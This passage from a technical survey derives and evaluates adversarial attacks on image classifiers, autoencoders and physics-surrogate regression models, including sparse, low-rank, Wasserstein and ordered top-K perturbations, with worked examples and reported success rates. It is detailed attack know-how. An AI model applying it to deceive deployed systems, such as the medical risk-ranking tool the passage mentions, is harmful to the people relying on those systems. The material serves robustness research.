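The exact projection almost has a closed form. The attacker subtracts some amount λ from the magnitude of every entry, replaces negative results with zero, restores the signs and clips to the pixel range. The correct λ is the smallest non-negative value that brings the result within the budget, and the attacker can find it quickly by sorting. In the example, λ is zero because clipping to the pixel range alone reduces the perturbation's size to 0.45.

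### Linear equalities and consistent attacks

An attacker may want to leave some linear property of the input unchanged, which requires a·η = 0 for a fixed vector a. For example, the constraint η₁ + η₂ + η₃ = 0 keeps the total brightness of a three-pixel image constant.

Under ℓ2, a closed form survives. The attacker splits the gradient into a multiple of a and a remainder perpendicular to a:

∇L = ((a·∇L)/‖a‖₂²)·a + g, with a·g = 0.

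If a·η = 0, the first part contributes nothing to ∇L·η, so the attacker only has to minimise g·η. The solution is the usual ℓ2 step with g in place of the gradient:

η = −ε·g/‖g‖₂.

With a = (1, 1, 1) in the running example, g is the gradient minus its mean, (1, −2, 1). Since g has length √6, the smallest budget that brings the linearised margin to zero rises from 1/3 to 1/√6 ≈ 0.41. With several equality constraints, the attacker removes the gradient's component in the span of the constraint vectors.

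The projection does not carry over to ℓ∞. The sign step for g = (1, −2, 1) is −ε·(1, −1, 1), whose entries sum to −ε instead of zero. To find the correct limit, note that subtracting any multiple μ of a from the gradient leaves ∇L·η unchanged when a·η = 0. Hölder's inequality therefore applies to every μ, and the tightest of these bounds is attainable. The largest possible drop in the linearised margin is

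ε · min ‖∇L − μa‖q, with the minimum over all numbers μ.

In the example with the ℓ∞ norm, the best μ is 2, the median of the gradient's entries, and the norm is 0 + 3 + 0 = 3. The perturbation ε·(−½, 1, −½) achieves the corresponding drop of 3ε, compared with 5ε without the equality constraint. For general a, μ is a weighted median, which is easy to compute, but the sign of the gradient alone no longer gives the attack.

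The same formula appears in work on perturbations that leave the true label unchanged. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study a case in which the attacker can handle the oracle condition directly instead of replacing it with a norm budget. The true label depends on a linear score w*·x, and the attacked model uses another linear score, w·x, with the sign deciding the class. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's answer but leaves the true score the same, which means that w*·η = 0. Such an attack exists if and only if

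ε · min ‖w − μw*‖q ≥ |w·x|.

This is the equality-constrained programme with a = w*. Under ℓ2, the minimum is the length of the part of w perpendicular to w*. The closer the model is to the true rule, the shorter this part is and the larger the budget a consistent attack needs. If the cosine of the angle between w and w* is 0.9, the perpendicular part has 0.44 times the length of w, so the attacker needs about 2.3 times the ordinary budget.

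Even a small disagreement between the model and the true rule matters in high dimensions. For Gaussian inputs, Vilucchio and colleagues derive the exact probability that a consistent attack exists. With 784 coordinates, a typical input ℓ2 length of 1, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, this probability is about 78% when the cosine is 0.9 and about 31% when it is 0.99. As the number of coordinates grows, the probability approaches one for a typical model, unless the model matches the true rule perfectly.

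Keeping the true score fixed is stricter than keeping the true label, since a score can change without crossing zero. The frequency of consistent attacks is therefore a lower bound on the frequency of attacks that preserve the label. The ordinary error rate under attack is an upper bound, because it also counts perturbations that change the true label. The result depends on knowing w*, and nobody has such a formula for photographs. An attacker on an image classifier can apply the equality constraint only to properties that are easy to write down, such as brightness.

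### Changing only a few pixels

The ℓ1 solution changes a single coordinate, which in a colour image is the red, green or blue value of one pixel. Balda and colleagues divide the coordinates into groups, such as one per pixel, and allow the attacker to change only one group, by at most ε per coordinate. Within a group, the best choice is the sign step, which lowers the linearised margin by ε times the sum of |dᵢ| over the group. The attacker computes this sum for every group and changes the group with the largest sum.

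Suppose one pixel has gradient entries (5, 0, 0) and another has (2, −2, 2). The ℓ1 attack changes the first pixel because it contains the largest single entry. The group rule selects the second because the absolute values of its entries sum to 6, compared with 5 for the first. To respect the pixel range as well, the attacker replaces ε in each term with the smaller of ε and the distance that the coordinate can still move in the useful direction, then picks the group with the largest total.

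As with an ℓ0 budget, the permitted perturbations do not form a convex set. Checking every group still finds the exact minimum, and it also solves the convex programme of minimising the same linear function over the set's convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of the set's points. The two minima are equal because a linear function's value at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its values at those points, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

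Here the convex hull is the set of perturbations for which the largest change in each group, summed over the groups, is at most ε. This sum is a norm, and its dual norm is the largest sum of |dᵢ| within any one group, so the single-subset rule is the closed-form solution for another norm budget. For the quadratic objectives that arise in regression, choosing the signs within a group itself becomes a hard problem.

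If the attacker may change k groups, choosing the k with the largest sums is best for the linearised margin. Balda and colleagues use an iterative version that changes one group at a time and computes a new gradient before choosing the next. It excludes groups it has already changed, so T iterations change T different groups.

The pixel attacks were tested on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, trained on CIFAR-10. Changing one pixel had little effect on the reconstruction. Changing 100 pixels, or about 10% of the image, damaged it substantially more than random changes to the same number of pixels. These results are averages over 20 images, and the experiments do not include a pixel attack on a classifier.

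### SAIF, a sparse Frank-Wolfe attack

In *SAIF*, Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022) limit both the number of altered coordinates and the size of each change. They write the perturbed image as x + s⊙p, where ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. The vector p holds the changes, each at most ε in magnitude, and the mask s determines where they apply. The entries of s lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most k.

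The permitted masks are the convex hull of the binary masks with at most k ones. SAIF can therefore use the Frank-Wolfe method, with one linear minimisation step for p and one for s, both of which have closed forms. For p, the solution is a sign step. For s, the attack sets the k entries with the most negative derivatives to one and all others to zero. If fewer than k derivatives are negative, only the entries with negative derivatives become one.

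Each of the two subproblems is convex after linearisation. Optimising s and p together is nonconvex even for a linear classifier, because the perturbation is their product. If s and p are both zero, for instance, both derivatives vanish and the attack cannot move. Averaging masks also loses exact sparsity, since the average of two different masks can change more than k coordinates. Imtiaz and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the final perturbation changes at most k coordinates.

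SAIF was tested on 5,000 ImageNet images of 299 × 299 pixels, each with 268,203 colour values. With 600 values changed, each by any amount within the pixel range, SAIF made the network Inception-v3 assign a randomly chosen target class to every image. Homotopy-Attack, an earlier sparse method, succeeded on 91% of images and GreedyFool on 19%. With 100 values changed, SAIF succeeded on 56%, GreedyFool on 0.4% and Homotopy-Attack on none.

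In untargeted attacks that changed 1,000 values by at most 10 each on the 0 to 255 scale, SAIF succeeded on 89% of images and GreedyFool on 41%. But with ten changed values and a limit of 100 on each, SAIF failed on every image, while two other attacks succeeded on 2% to 5% of images and another on 0.8%.

SAIF took about 15 seconds per image, compared with 1,500 for Homotopy-Attack and 1.7 for GreedyFool. GreedyFool also needs a separately trained generator for each target network, so its running time per image understates the total computation it needs. On ResNet-50, Homotopy-Attack had a success rate of zero in every targeted setting, including those where it succeeded on every image against Inception-v3. It may have been set up incorrectly for ResNet-50, so the comparison on that network is weak evidence that SAIF is better.

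### Low-rank perturbations

The ℓp norms considered so far ignore how pixels are arranged, so rearranging a smooth perturbation into scattered dots leaves them unchanged. *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2021) instead treats the perturbation as a matrix and limits its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values.

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of terms σuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors and each singular value σ is non-negative. Each term has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of the same row. The nuclear norm plays the role for singular values that the ℓ1 norm plays for coordinates, and its dual is the largest singular value. For a nuclear-norm budget ρ and a gradient matrix G, the norm-constrained solution is therefore

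N = −ρ·u₁v₁ᵀ,

where u₁ and v₁ are the singular vectors of G that belong to its largest singular value σ₁. This perturbation lowers the linearised margin by ρσ₁. For example, if G has the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), it already has rank one, with σ₁ = √10. The solution then changes each pixel in proportion to the corresponding entry of G.

The closed form is one reason to choose the Frank-Wolfe method here. Computing it requires only the top pair of singular vectors, which the iterative Lanczos algorithm can find without a full singular value decomposition, whereas projecting onto the nuclear-norm ball generally requires one. Starting from zero, t Frank-Wolfe steps produce a perturbation of rank at most t. Kazemi and colleagues found that these perturbations look like blurring and concentrate on the main object in the image.

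The pixel range is imposed only once, by clipping the final image, because minimising a linear function over the norm budget and the pixel range together has no simple solution. Clipping never increases a perturbation's ℓp norm, but it can increase its nuclear norm and so push it over the budget. Suppose a perturbation raises all four pixels of a 2 × 2 image by 0.1, which gives a nuclear norm of 0.2. If one pixel is already white, clipping reduces its change to zero, and the nuclear norm rises to about 0.224.

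A variant divides the image into regions and sums the perturbation's nuclear norms over them, so each step blurs one region. The printed rule selects the region whose gradient has the largest nuclear norm, but the dual norm requires the one whose gradient has the largest singular value. Suppose one region's gradient has singular values 3 and 3, and another's has 4 and 0. The nuclear norms are 6 and 4, so the printed rule selects the first region. A rank-one step of nuclear norm ρ can lower the linearised margin by only 3ρ there, compared with 4ρ in the second region.

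On CIFAR-10, Kazemi and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 network that had been hardened by training on PGD attacks.

| Attack on the hardened ResNet-18 | Accuracy under attack | Mean ℓ2 size of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 49.95% | 1.68 |
| Nuclear norm, budget 1 | 44.28% | 1.38 |
| Nuclear norm, budget 3 | 3.06% | 3.37 |

With a budget of 1, the nuclear-norm attack was moderately stronger than PGD, even though its perturbations were smaller on average in ℓ2. The larger drop, to 3%, is harder to compare with PGD's result because those perturbations were twice as large as PGD's in ℓ2 and exceeded the size that Kazemi and colleagues judged imperceptible on this dataset. The network had also trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and its robustness extended only partly to this different kind of change.

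### Moving brightness between pixels

The Wasserstein distance measures how much work it takes to turn one image into another by moving brightness between pixels. Shifting an object by one pixel can greatly change many pixel values, which makes the ℓp norm of the change large, but the Wasserstein distance is small because the brightness moves only a short way.

Let Πᵢⱼ be the amount of brightness moved from pixel i to pixel j, and let Cᵢⱼ be the distance between the two pixels. For each pixel i, the amounts Πᵢⱼ must add up to its brightness xᵢ, where Πᵢᵢ is the brightness that stays in place. The Wasserstein distance between two images of equal total brightness is the smallest sum of ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ over all pairs of pixels, among the plans Π that turn one image into the other. Brightness that stays in place adds nothing to this sum because Cᵢᵢ = 0.

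*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) optimises the transport plan Π instead of the image. Linearising the objective gives a linear programme that minimises the sum of Πᵢⱼhⱼ over i and j, subject to a limit δ on the transport cost. Here hⱼ is the change in the linearised objective per unit of brightness added to pixel j.

This programme has no closed-form solution, but the attacker can solve its dual by searching over a single variable λ, a penalty per unit of transport cost that replaces the cost limit. For a given λ, each pixel i can send its brightness to the pixel j with the lowest hⱼ + λCᵢⱼ, independently of the other pixels. The attacker raises λ if the resulting plan exceeds the cost limit and lowers λ if the plan leaves some of the budget unused.

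Recovering the plan from λ is harder. Suppose pixel i has brightness 1 and hᵢ = 0, and it can either keep its brightness or send it a distance of 1 to pixel j, where hⱼ = −2. All the brightness moves when λ is below 2, and none moves when λ is above 2. With a transport budget of 0.5, the optimal plan moves half the brightness, but at λ = 2 every split is equally good, so a small numerical error can produce a plan that exceeds the budget.

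Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a small entropy term to the objective. Each pixel then spreads its brightness over several destinations, with larger shares going to those where hⱼ + λCᵢⱼ is lower. These shares vary smoothly with λ, so the transport cost changes continuously and the attacker can find the λ at which the plan exactly uses the budget. In their experiments, the search usually halved the interval for λ 15 times. The result only approximately solves the linear programme, but the error shrinks as the entropy term does.

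The size of the plan is a more serious obstacle, since Π has about 22.7 billion entries for a 224 × 224 colour image. Wu and colleagues reduce this to under 4 million by allowing brightness to move only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood and within one colour channel. Any attack they find under this restriction is also valid for the original problem, but a better unrestricted attack may exist.

A transport plan can move so much brightness to one pixel that its value exceeds 1, the top of the pixel range. Clipping that pixel destroys brightness, so the two images no longer have the same total and the Wasserstein distance between them is undefined. Wu and colleagues instead finish with a quadratic programme that finds the nearest plan satisfying both the limit on transport cost and the pixel range.

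On MNIST, where many pixels are already white, leaving out this correction makes the attack look much stronger than it is. At a budget of 0.1 times the image's total brightness, the Frank-Wolfe attack reduced accuracy to 48.3% before the correction and to 67.5% after it.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.005, the corrected Frank-Wolfe attack reduced accuracy to 3.7%, and PGD with an exact projection onto the set of permitted plans reduced it to 3.4%. An earlier attack, which used an approximate projection, left accuracy at 65.6% even though it ignored the pixel range. All three attacks used the same distance and budget, so most of the model's apparent robustness to the earlier attack came from inaccurate optimisation.

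### Requiring an order among the classes

Constraints can also apply to the network's output. An ordered top-K attack requires the K highest-scoring classes to match a chosen list in order. *QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) gives the example of a tool that sorts patients by cancer risk. If an attacker changes the top prediction from "very high risk" to "moderate", followed by "low" and "minimal", the ranking is plausible and less likely to arouse suspicion than a random one.

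If the chosen classes are t₁ to t_K and zₗ is the logit of class l, the requirement is

z_{t₁} > z_{t₂} > … > z_{t_K} > zⱼ for every class j that is not on the list.

This requires one fewer inequality than there are classes, whatever the value of K. With 1,000 classes and K = 20, there are 19 inequalities within the list and 980 between the last listed class and the rest.

Most image networks end with a linear layer, which computes the logits from a vector of features. The inequalities are therefore exactly linear in the features. QuadAttacK finds the feature vector that satisfies them all while staying as close as possible to the current one in ℓ2 distance. This is a quadratic programme, with a convex quadratic objective and linear constraints. As with an ordinary targeted attack, the solution has no general closed form, so QuadAttacK uses a numerical solver.

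Suppose the features equal the logits and a picture scores 3 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "ostrich". The attacker wants "ostrich" ranked first and "cat" second. Without a minimum gap, the closest solution is a three-way tie at 4/3. If the attacker requires each score to exceed the next by at least 1, the closest solution is 1/3 for "dog", 4/3 for "cat" and 7/3 for "ostrich".

The solver finds the desired features, but not an image that produces them. QuadAttacK therefore adds the distance between the network's current features and the desired ones to a penalty on the size of the image perturbation, and uses backpropagation to update the image by one step. It then solves a new quadratic programme from the updated image's features. Each programme is convex, but the search for a matching image is not, and there may be no matching image close to the original.

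Earlier ordered attacks replaced the inequalities with a single loss. One such loss extends Carlini and Wagner's penalty to K classes. Paniagua and colleagues illustrate its weakness with three target classes that are already in the right order but still rank below an unwanted class. The loss pushes the unwanted class's logit down and all three target logits up by the same amount, but it doesn't preserve the order of the targets. A change in the image may affect the three logits differently and undo their correct order.

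Paniagua and colleagues tested QuadAttacK on ImageNet with two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. The strongest earlier method, adversarial distillation, often failed completely for lists of more than 10 classes (K > 10). QuadAttacK succeeded for lists of up to 20, with 60 optimisation steps and one setting of the weight balancing the objective against the perturbation's size. It also had higher success rates than earlier methods for K = 5, but only matched them for K = 1, the ordinary targeted attack. The quadratic programme therefore helps most when the attacker must satisfy many ordering conditions at once.

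A successor, RisingAttacK, solves the quadratic programme over the image instead of the features. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu presented it in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations of the Right Singular Vectors of the Adversarial Jacobian* (2025). It uses sequential quadratic programming, which linearises the ordering conditions around the current image, solves for a small perturbation that meets them, and repeats from the new image. The programme measures the image perturbation directly, but the linearised conditions are only approximate because the layers before the final one are nonlinear.

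Each linearised condition limits the inner product of the perturbation with the gradient of the difference between two logits. Any part of the perturbation perpendicular to all these gradients increases its ℓ2 norm without helping to satisfy a condition. Apart from the effect of pixel limits, the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm is therefore a linear combination of the gradients. If the gradients are the rows of a matrix, its right singular vectors with nonzero singular values form an orthogonal basis for these combinations.

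## Regression models and the limits of convexity

A regression model, such as an autoencoder or a network that adds colour to greyscale photographs, has no class boundary to cross, so the attacker tries to make its output as wrong as possible. If f(x) is the vector of outputs and y is the correct answer, the problem in the second paper by Balda and colleagues is to

maximise ‖y − f(x + η)‖₂² subject to ‖η‖ₚ ≤ ε.

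The attacker often does not know the correct output, y. For an autoencoder, y is the clean input, but for a model that colours greyscale photographs, y is the true colours, which the photograph does not contain. Balda and colleagues therefore assume the model is accurate on clean inputs and use f(x) in place of y.

They then linearise the model as f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + Jη, where J is the Jacobian. If e = f(x) − y is the error on the clean input, the objective becomes

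‖e + Jη‖₂² = ‖e‖₂² + 2e·Jη + ‖Jη‖₂².

Using f(x) in place of y makes e zero, so the attacker maximises ‖Jη‖₂² within the norm budget. The largest value of ‖Jη‖₂ over all η with ‖η‖ₚ ≤ 1 is the operator norm of J from ℓp to ℓ2.

### Maximising a convex function

The function ‖Jη‖₂² and the norm budget are both convex, but the problem is not a convex programme because the attacker is maximising the function. A convex function can have several local maxima with different values. For example, η² + η on the interval from −1 to 1 has a local maximum of 0 at the left end and its global maximum of 2 at the right end. Attacks on a linearised margin avoid this difficulty because maximising a linear function is the same as minimising its negative, which is also linear.

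Convexity still narrows the search to the extreme points of the budget, such as the corners of a cube. Every perturbation within the budget is a weighted average of extreme points, and a convex function's value at a weighted average is at most the weighted average of its values at those points, so some extreme point attains the maximum. With n coordinates, the ℓ1 budget has only 2n corners, while the ℓ∞ budget has 2ⁿ.

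Models with a single output are easy to attack under any norm. The Jacobian is one row of weights w, and the attacker only has to make w·η as large or as small as possible. For a linear model, as in the earlier example from Ribeiro and Schön, the worst-case squared error is (|e| + ε‖w‖q)². With w = (2, −1, 2), a clean error of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the squared error rises from 0.25 to 1.

In *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025) used FGSM to attack a regression model that predicted signal loss in a simulated 5G network. The attack raised the mean squared error from 38.51 to 51.40. However, they applied the same ε to features measured in metres, degrees, watts and seconds, apparently without rescaling them. A change that is negligible for a distance in metres can be enormous for a received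 power in watts, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of small perturbations.

### The ℓ2 and ℓ1 solutions

Take a model with three inputs and two outputs whose Jacobian has the rows (5, 1, 2) and (0, 4, −2), and let the budget be 1.

Under ℓ2, the best perturbation is the unit vector that J stretches most. This is the right singular vector for the largest singular value, or equivalently the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue. In the example the rows are perpendicular, so the vector is the longer row normalised, (5, 1, 2)/√30, and the squared output change is 30. The opposite perturbation does equally well in the linearised model, but the real network may respond differently to the two, so the attacker can try both.

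The singular vector can be a poor choice if the model already makes an error on the clean input. As the budget ε shrinks, 2e·Jη shrinks in proportion to ε and ‖Jη‖₂² in proportion to ε², so the best direction approaches Jᵀe. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2025) makes this point about networks that approximate physics simulations. If e = (0, 0.5) in the example and the budget is 0.1, a step along Jᵀe raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.90, while a step along the singular vector raises it only to 0.55. The singular vector is the better of the two for budgets above about 0.45.

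Under an ℓ1 constraint, the attacker puts the whole perturbation on the coordinate whose column of J has the largest ℓ2 norm. By the triangle inequality, ‖Jη‖₂ is at most the sum of |ηₖ| times the norm of column k, so spreading the perturbation over several coordinates cannot make ‖Jη‖₂ larger. The columns in the example have squared norms 25, 17 and 8, so the attacker changes only the first coordinate. On a greyscale image, this is a single-pixel attack.

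In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) used column norms to explain attacks that change only a few inputs. They attacked four networks that predict pressure and velocity throughout a heat exchanger from 102 inputs, and searched for the input changes without gradients. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the relative output error from about 1.5% to at least 30%.

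To measure how concentrated the sensitivity is, they divide the squared sum of the column norms by the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if one column accounts for all the sensitivity and 102 if all columns have equal norms. They attribute the limited vulnerability of the most concentrated network, POD-DeepONet, partly to its low average column norm. But an average over 102 columns can be low even when one column is large. The fourth column of the table below therefore shows an average that gives more weight to large norms, calculated by dividing the sum of the norms by the concentration measure.

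| Network | Mean column norm | Concentration measure | Weighted mean norm | Success with one changed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 0.0003 | 1.02 | 0.030 | 24.5% |
| S-DeepONet | 0.0008 | 4.35 | 0.019 | 17.1% |
| MIMONet | 0.0023 | 31.9 | 0.0073 | 9.4% |
| NOMAD | 0.0022 | 31.3 | 0.0072 | 8.6% |

The weighted mean ranks the networks in the same order as their success rates, as the ℓ1 solution would suggest. The two orders match less closely if success requires only a 20% error, and four networks is a small sample. With three changed inputs, the success rate jumps to 94.5% on S-DeepONet but reaches only 25.2% on POD-DeepONet, because POD-DeepONet has hardly any sensitivity outside its dominant column. Random changes to three inputs of S-DeepONet succeeded in only 1.0% of cases.

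### The ℓ∞ problem and MaxCut

Under ℓ∞, some corner of the cube is optimal, so the attacker has to choose a sign for every coordinate. Reversing all the signs gives the same squared output change, so the example has only four cases to compare.

| Signs | Output change Jη | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +) | (8, 2) | 68 |
| (+, +, −) | (4, 6) | 52 |
| (+, −, +) | (6, −6) | 72 |
| (+, −, −) | (2, −2) | 8 |

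The best choice is (+, −, +). The first two rows are also local maxima, because moving any coordinate slightly back towards zero lowers the objective. An attack that takes small gradient steps and reaches one of these corners will stay there.

Full enumeration is infeasible for images, because a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸³ cases, a number with 236 digits. The problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Such an algorithm would also yield polynomial-time solutions to a large family of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

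The hardness follows from MaxCut, the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Any graph can be represented by a matrix J with one column per node and one row per edge, where each row has 1 and −1 in the columns of the edge's two endpoints and zeros elsewhere. If the signs in η stand for the two groups, an edge contributes (±2)² = 4 to ‖Jη‖₂² when its endpoints are in different groups and zero otherwise. The best ℓ∞ perturbation therefore gives the largest cut, so finding it is NP-hard because MaxCut is. Balda and colleagues cite a hardness proof for a closely related operator norm.

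The problem is hard when there are many coordinates. A single-pixel attack on a colour image involves three values per pixel, so there are only four sign patterns to check for each one.

### Semidefinite relaxation and the greedy rule

One way to approximate the answer is to relax the problem into a convex one. With a budget of 1, the objective is the sum of ρᵢρⱼ(Jᵢ·Jⱼ) over all pairs i and j, where ρᵢ is the sign of coordinate i and Jᵢ is column i. The relaxation replaces each sign with a unit vector uᵢ and each product ρᵢρⱼ with the inner product uᵢ·uⱼ. These inner products form a positive semidefinite matrix (symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues) whose diagonal entries are all 1. Such matrices form a convex set and the objective is linear in their entries, so the relaxed problem is a semidefinite programme, a type of convex programme.

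Every choice of signs is also an allowed choice of vectors, so the relaxed maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum. In the example, the relaxed maximum is about 73.3 and the true maximum is 72. The attacker still has to turn the vectors back into signs, for instance by dividing them with a random plane through the origin.

The difficulty is the running time, which Balda and colleagues give as O(n⁶). At that rate, doubling the number of coordinates multiplies the running time by 64, and going from an MNIST image with 784 values to a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 multiplies it by about 3,600.

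They therefore propose a greedy rule. The attacker sorts the columns from longest to shortest, gives the first a plus sign and then gives each later column the sign that makes the running sum longer. In the example:

1. The first column gives the sum (5, 0).
2. The second column, (1, 4), has an inner product of 5 with this sum, so its sign is plus and the sum becomes (6, 4).
3. The third column, (2, −2), has an inner product of 12 − 8 = 4 with this sum, so its sign is also plus and the sum becomes (8, 2).

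The squared length is 68, about 94% of the maximum of 72. The rule picks the wrong sign for the second column because it fixes that sign before using the third column. Checking afterwards whether reversing any single sign increases the length would find the optimum here.

Balda and colleagues note that the greedy rule has no optimality guarantee. Its result does have a lower bound, however. Adding a column with the better sign increases the squared length of the sum by at least the squared length of that column, so the final squared length is at least the sum of the squared column lengths, which is 25 + 17 + 8 = 50 in the example. This is also the average over random signs, so in the linearised model the greedy rule never does worse than the average for random noise.

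### A linear version and the zero gradient

The quadratic attacks, as Balda and colleagues formulate them, require the whole Jacobian. An autoencoder for colour images of 680 × 480 pixels has about 980,000 inputs and as many outputs, so its Jacobian has about 9.6·10¹¹ entries and takes up 3.8 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Balda and colleagues give the number of entries as around 8·10¹¹, after rounding.

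They avoid storing J by linearising the squared error itself, whose gradient at the clean input is

∇‖f(x) − y‖₂² = 2Jᵀ(f(x) − y).

Backpropagation computes this vector directly, and the closed-form solutions for classifiers then apply. (The paper's summary table accidentally swaps the solutions of the linear and quadratic problems.)

But if the attacker uses f(x) in place of y, the error is zero at the clean input. This is its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and a first-order method has no direction to follow. Balda and colleagues solve this by computing the gradient at a small random offset r from the clean input.

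At the random offset r, the gradient is approximately 2JᵀJr, so computing it approximates one step of power iteration, the standard way to find the top singular vector of J. Sun points out that an ℓ2 attack approximately performs this iteration if it repeatedly replaces its perturbation with the rescaled gradient while J stays constant. Attackers can therefore approximate the quadratic ℓ2 solution without storing J, so the memory problem is less serious under ℓ2 than Balda and colleagues suggest.

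Under ℓ∞, the attacker takes the signs of JᵀJr, and the result depends on the offset r. If r has equal magnitudes in every coordinate and random signs, one step in the example reaches the optimum of 72 half the time, 68 a quarter of the time, and 52 otherwise. Repeating the attack from several offsets and keeping the best result therefore helps.

The linear version is easy to iterate with Algorithm 1. The quadratic version is harder because the model's output differs from f(x) after the first step, so the term 2e·Jη reappears and the closed-form solutions no longer apply. Balda and colleagues leave an iterative quadratic attack to future work.

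### Experiments on autoencoders and colourisation

Balda and colleagues tested both versions on two fully connected autoencoders, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and on a colourisation network for STL-10, another collection of photographs. They measured output quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the mean squared error with the square of the largest pixel value. A fall of 10 dB means a tenfold increase in mean squared error.

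For comparison, they added random noise of the same size. Under ℓ2 this was a random Gaussian direction scaled to length ε, and under ℓ∞ it was ε or −ε in each coordinate with equal probability. They used the CIFAR-10 autoencoder for the pixel attacks described earlier. The table gives the results for the other two networks.

| Network | Main result |
|---|---|
| MNIST autoencoder | Repeated linear steps did more damage than one, but the one-step quadratic attack was competitive with them |
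| STL-10 colourisation | Repeated linear steps lowered PSNR by more than 10 dB |

In a sample image, the MNIST autoencoder removed random noise but not the perturbation from the quadratic ℓ∞ attack. The linearised model helps explain the difference. The autoencoder has a compression rate of 96%, so it presumably encodes a 784-pixel image as about 31 numbers, which would give its Jacobian at most 31 nonzero singular values. A random ℓ2 perturbation spreads its energy evenly over all 784 directions, so its squared effect on the output is on average at most 31/784, or about 4%, of that of the best perturbation of the same size.

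Like the pixel results, these are averages over only 20 images. The tenfold increase in squared error on colourisation is unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences between attacks could be. The experiments use one network per dataset, so differences between tasks could also come from the architecture or the images.

This matters for the claim that autoencoders are more robust than other networks. Balda and colleagues say their results agree with *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016), which found autoencoders much more resistant to attack than classifiers. But the attacks in that study aimed to make the autoencoder reconstruct a specific different image, which is harder than spoiling the reconstruction.

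Weak attacks may also explain part of the apparent robustness. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy et al., 2025) argues that gradients can vanish as they propagate back through layers with near-zero singular values. Its attack, GRILL, multiplies the change in the output by the sum of the changes in the intermediate layers, so the objective still has a usable gradient if the gradient from the output fades.

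They evaluated each setting on 2,000 samples, using one perturbation for all images. GRILL increased the output distortion by 38% to 57% over the strongest baseline on NVAE, an autoencoder with many near-zero singular values, and by 14% to 16% on DiffAE, where only one layer has this problem. On MAE, which has no such layers, GRILL brought no average gain. This pattern fits their explanation. To save computation, however, they ran the NVAE and DiffAE baselines only against the internal code, so these gains do not directly measure GRILL's advantage over an ordinary attack on the output.

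### When the correct answer also changes

When we use f(x) in place of y, we assume that a small perturbation should leave the output unchanged. This is reasonable for colourisation, since slight noise does not alter the true colours, but it is wrong for a network that predicts how a fluid will flow, because changing the starting conditions changes the correct prediction. A large ‖Jη‖₂ may then mean only that the network responds correctly.

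Sun distinguishes three objectives, which compare the perturbed output f(x + η) with different references:

- the model's own clean output, f(x)
- the correct answer for the clean input, G(x)
- the correct answer for the perturbed input, G(x + η).

Suppose the correct answer is always twice the input and the model computes it perfectly. A perturbation of 0.1 changes the output by 0.2, so the error is 0.2 under the first two objectives but zero under the third.

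The third objective requires computing G at new inputs. For physics problems, a numerical solver can do this, and if the solver is differentiable, the attacker can also use its Jacobian J_G. The linearised attack then maximises ‖e + (J − J_G)η‖₂², which depends on how differently the model and the solver respond to the perturbation. This objective is still convex, so maximising it under ℓ∞ remains difficult. If the clean error is nonzero, the gradient at the clean input usually is too, and the attack needs no random offset.

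Sun tested the objectives on three standard physics problems and found that attacks that used the solver more were generally stronger. In one fluid-flow example, the attack that used the solver's gradients raised the difference between model and solver from 34.82 to 263.9.

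## Convex programmes that keep the network's structure

A ReLU network is affine (a linear function plus a constant) on all inputs with the same activation pattern, the record of which units are on and which are off. Its logits therefore match their linear approximation exactly as long as no unit switches. The attacks in the earlier sections use the gradient of this affine function but don't check whether the pattern still holds at the perturbed input. An attacker can instead write the layers and the pattern into the convex programme, and then run that check.

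### Fixing the activation pattern

Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Generation of Low Distortion Adversarial Attacks via Convex Programming*, use this idea for targeted attacks. Let x₀ be the clean image, x the perturbed image and aᵢ a vector with a 1 for each unit of layer i that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The output of the first layer is then

y₁ = a₁ ⊙ (W₁x + b₁),

where ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. Each later hidden layer applies the same rule to the output of the layer before it, and the last layer computes the logits z.

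These equations are non-convex if a₁ and the other patterns depend on x. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix them at the pattern of the current image x′, which makes every equation linear. They then solve

minimise ‖x − x₀‖ₚ + λ‖x − x′‖₂

subject to the layer equations, z_t ≥ zₗ for every class l, and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 in every pixel,

where t is the target class. The solution becomes the new current image. The attacker runs the real network on it, records its pattern and solves the programme again. The procedure starts at the clean image and stops when the pattern no longer changes.

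The layer equations only add intermediate variables, which can be eliminated by substituting each equation into the next. This gives z = Vx + v, where V is the Jacobian of the logits at x′. The result is a minimum-norm programme with one linear inequality for each class other than the target, limits on the pixels and the penalty with weight λ. With λ = 0, the first iteration is the targeted attack on the linearised network that requires the target's logit to exceed every other logit.

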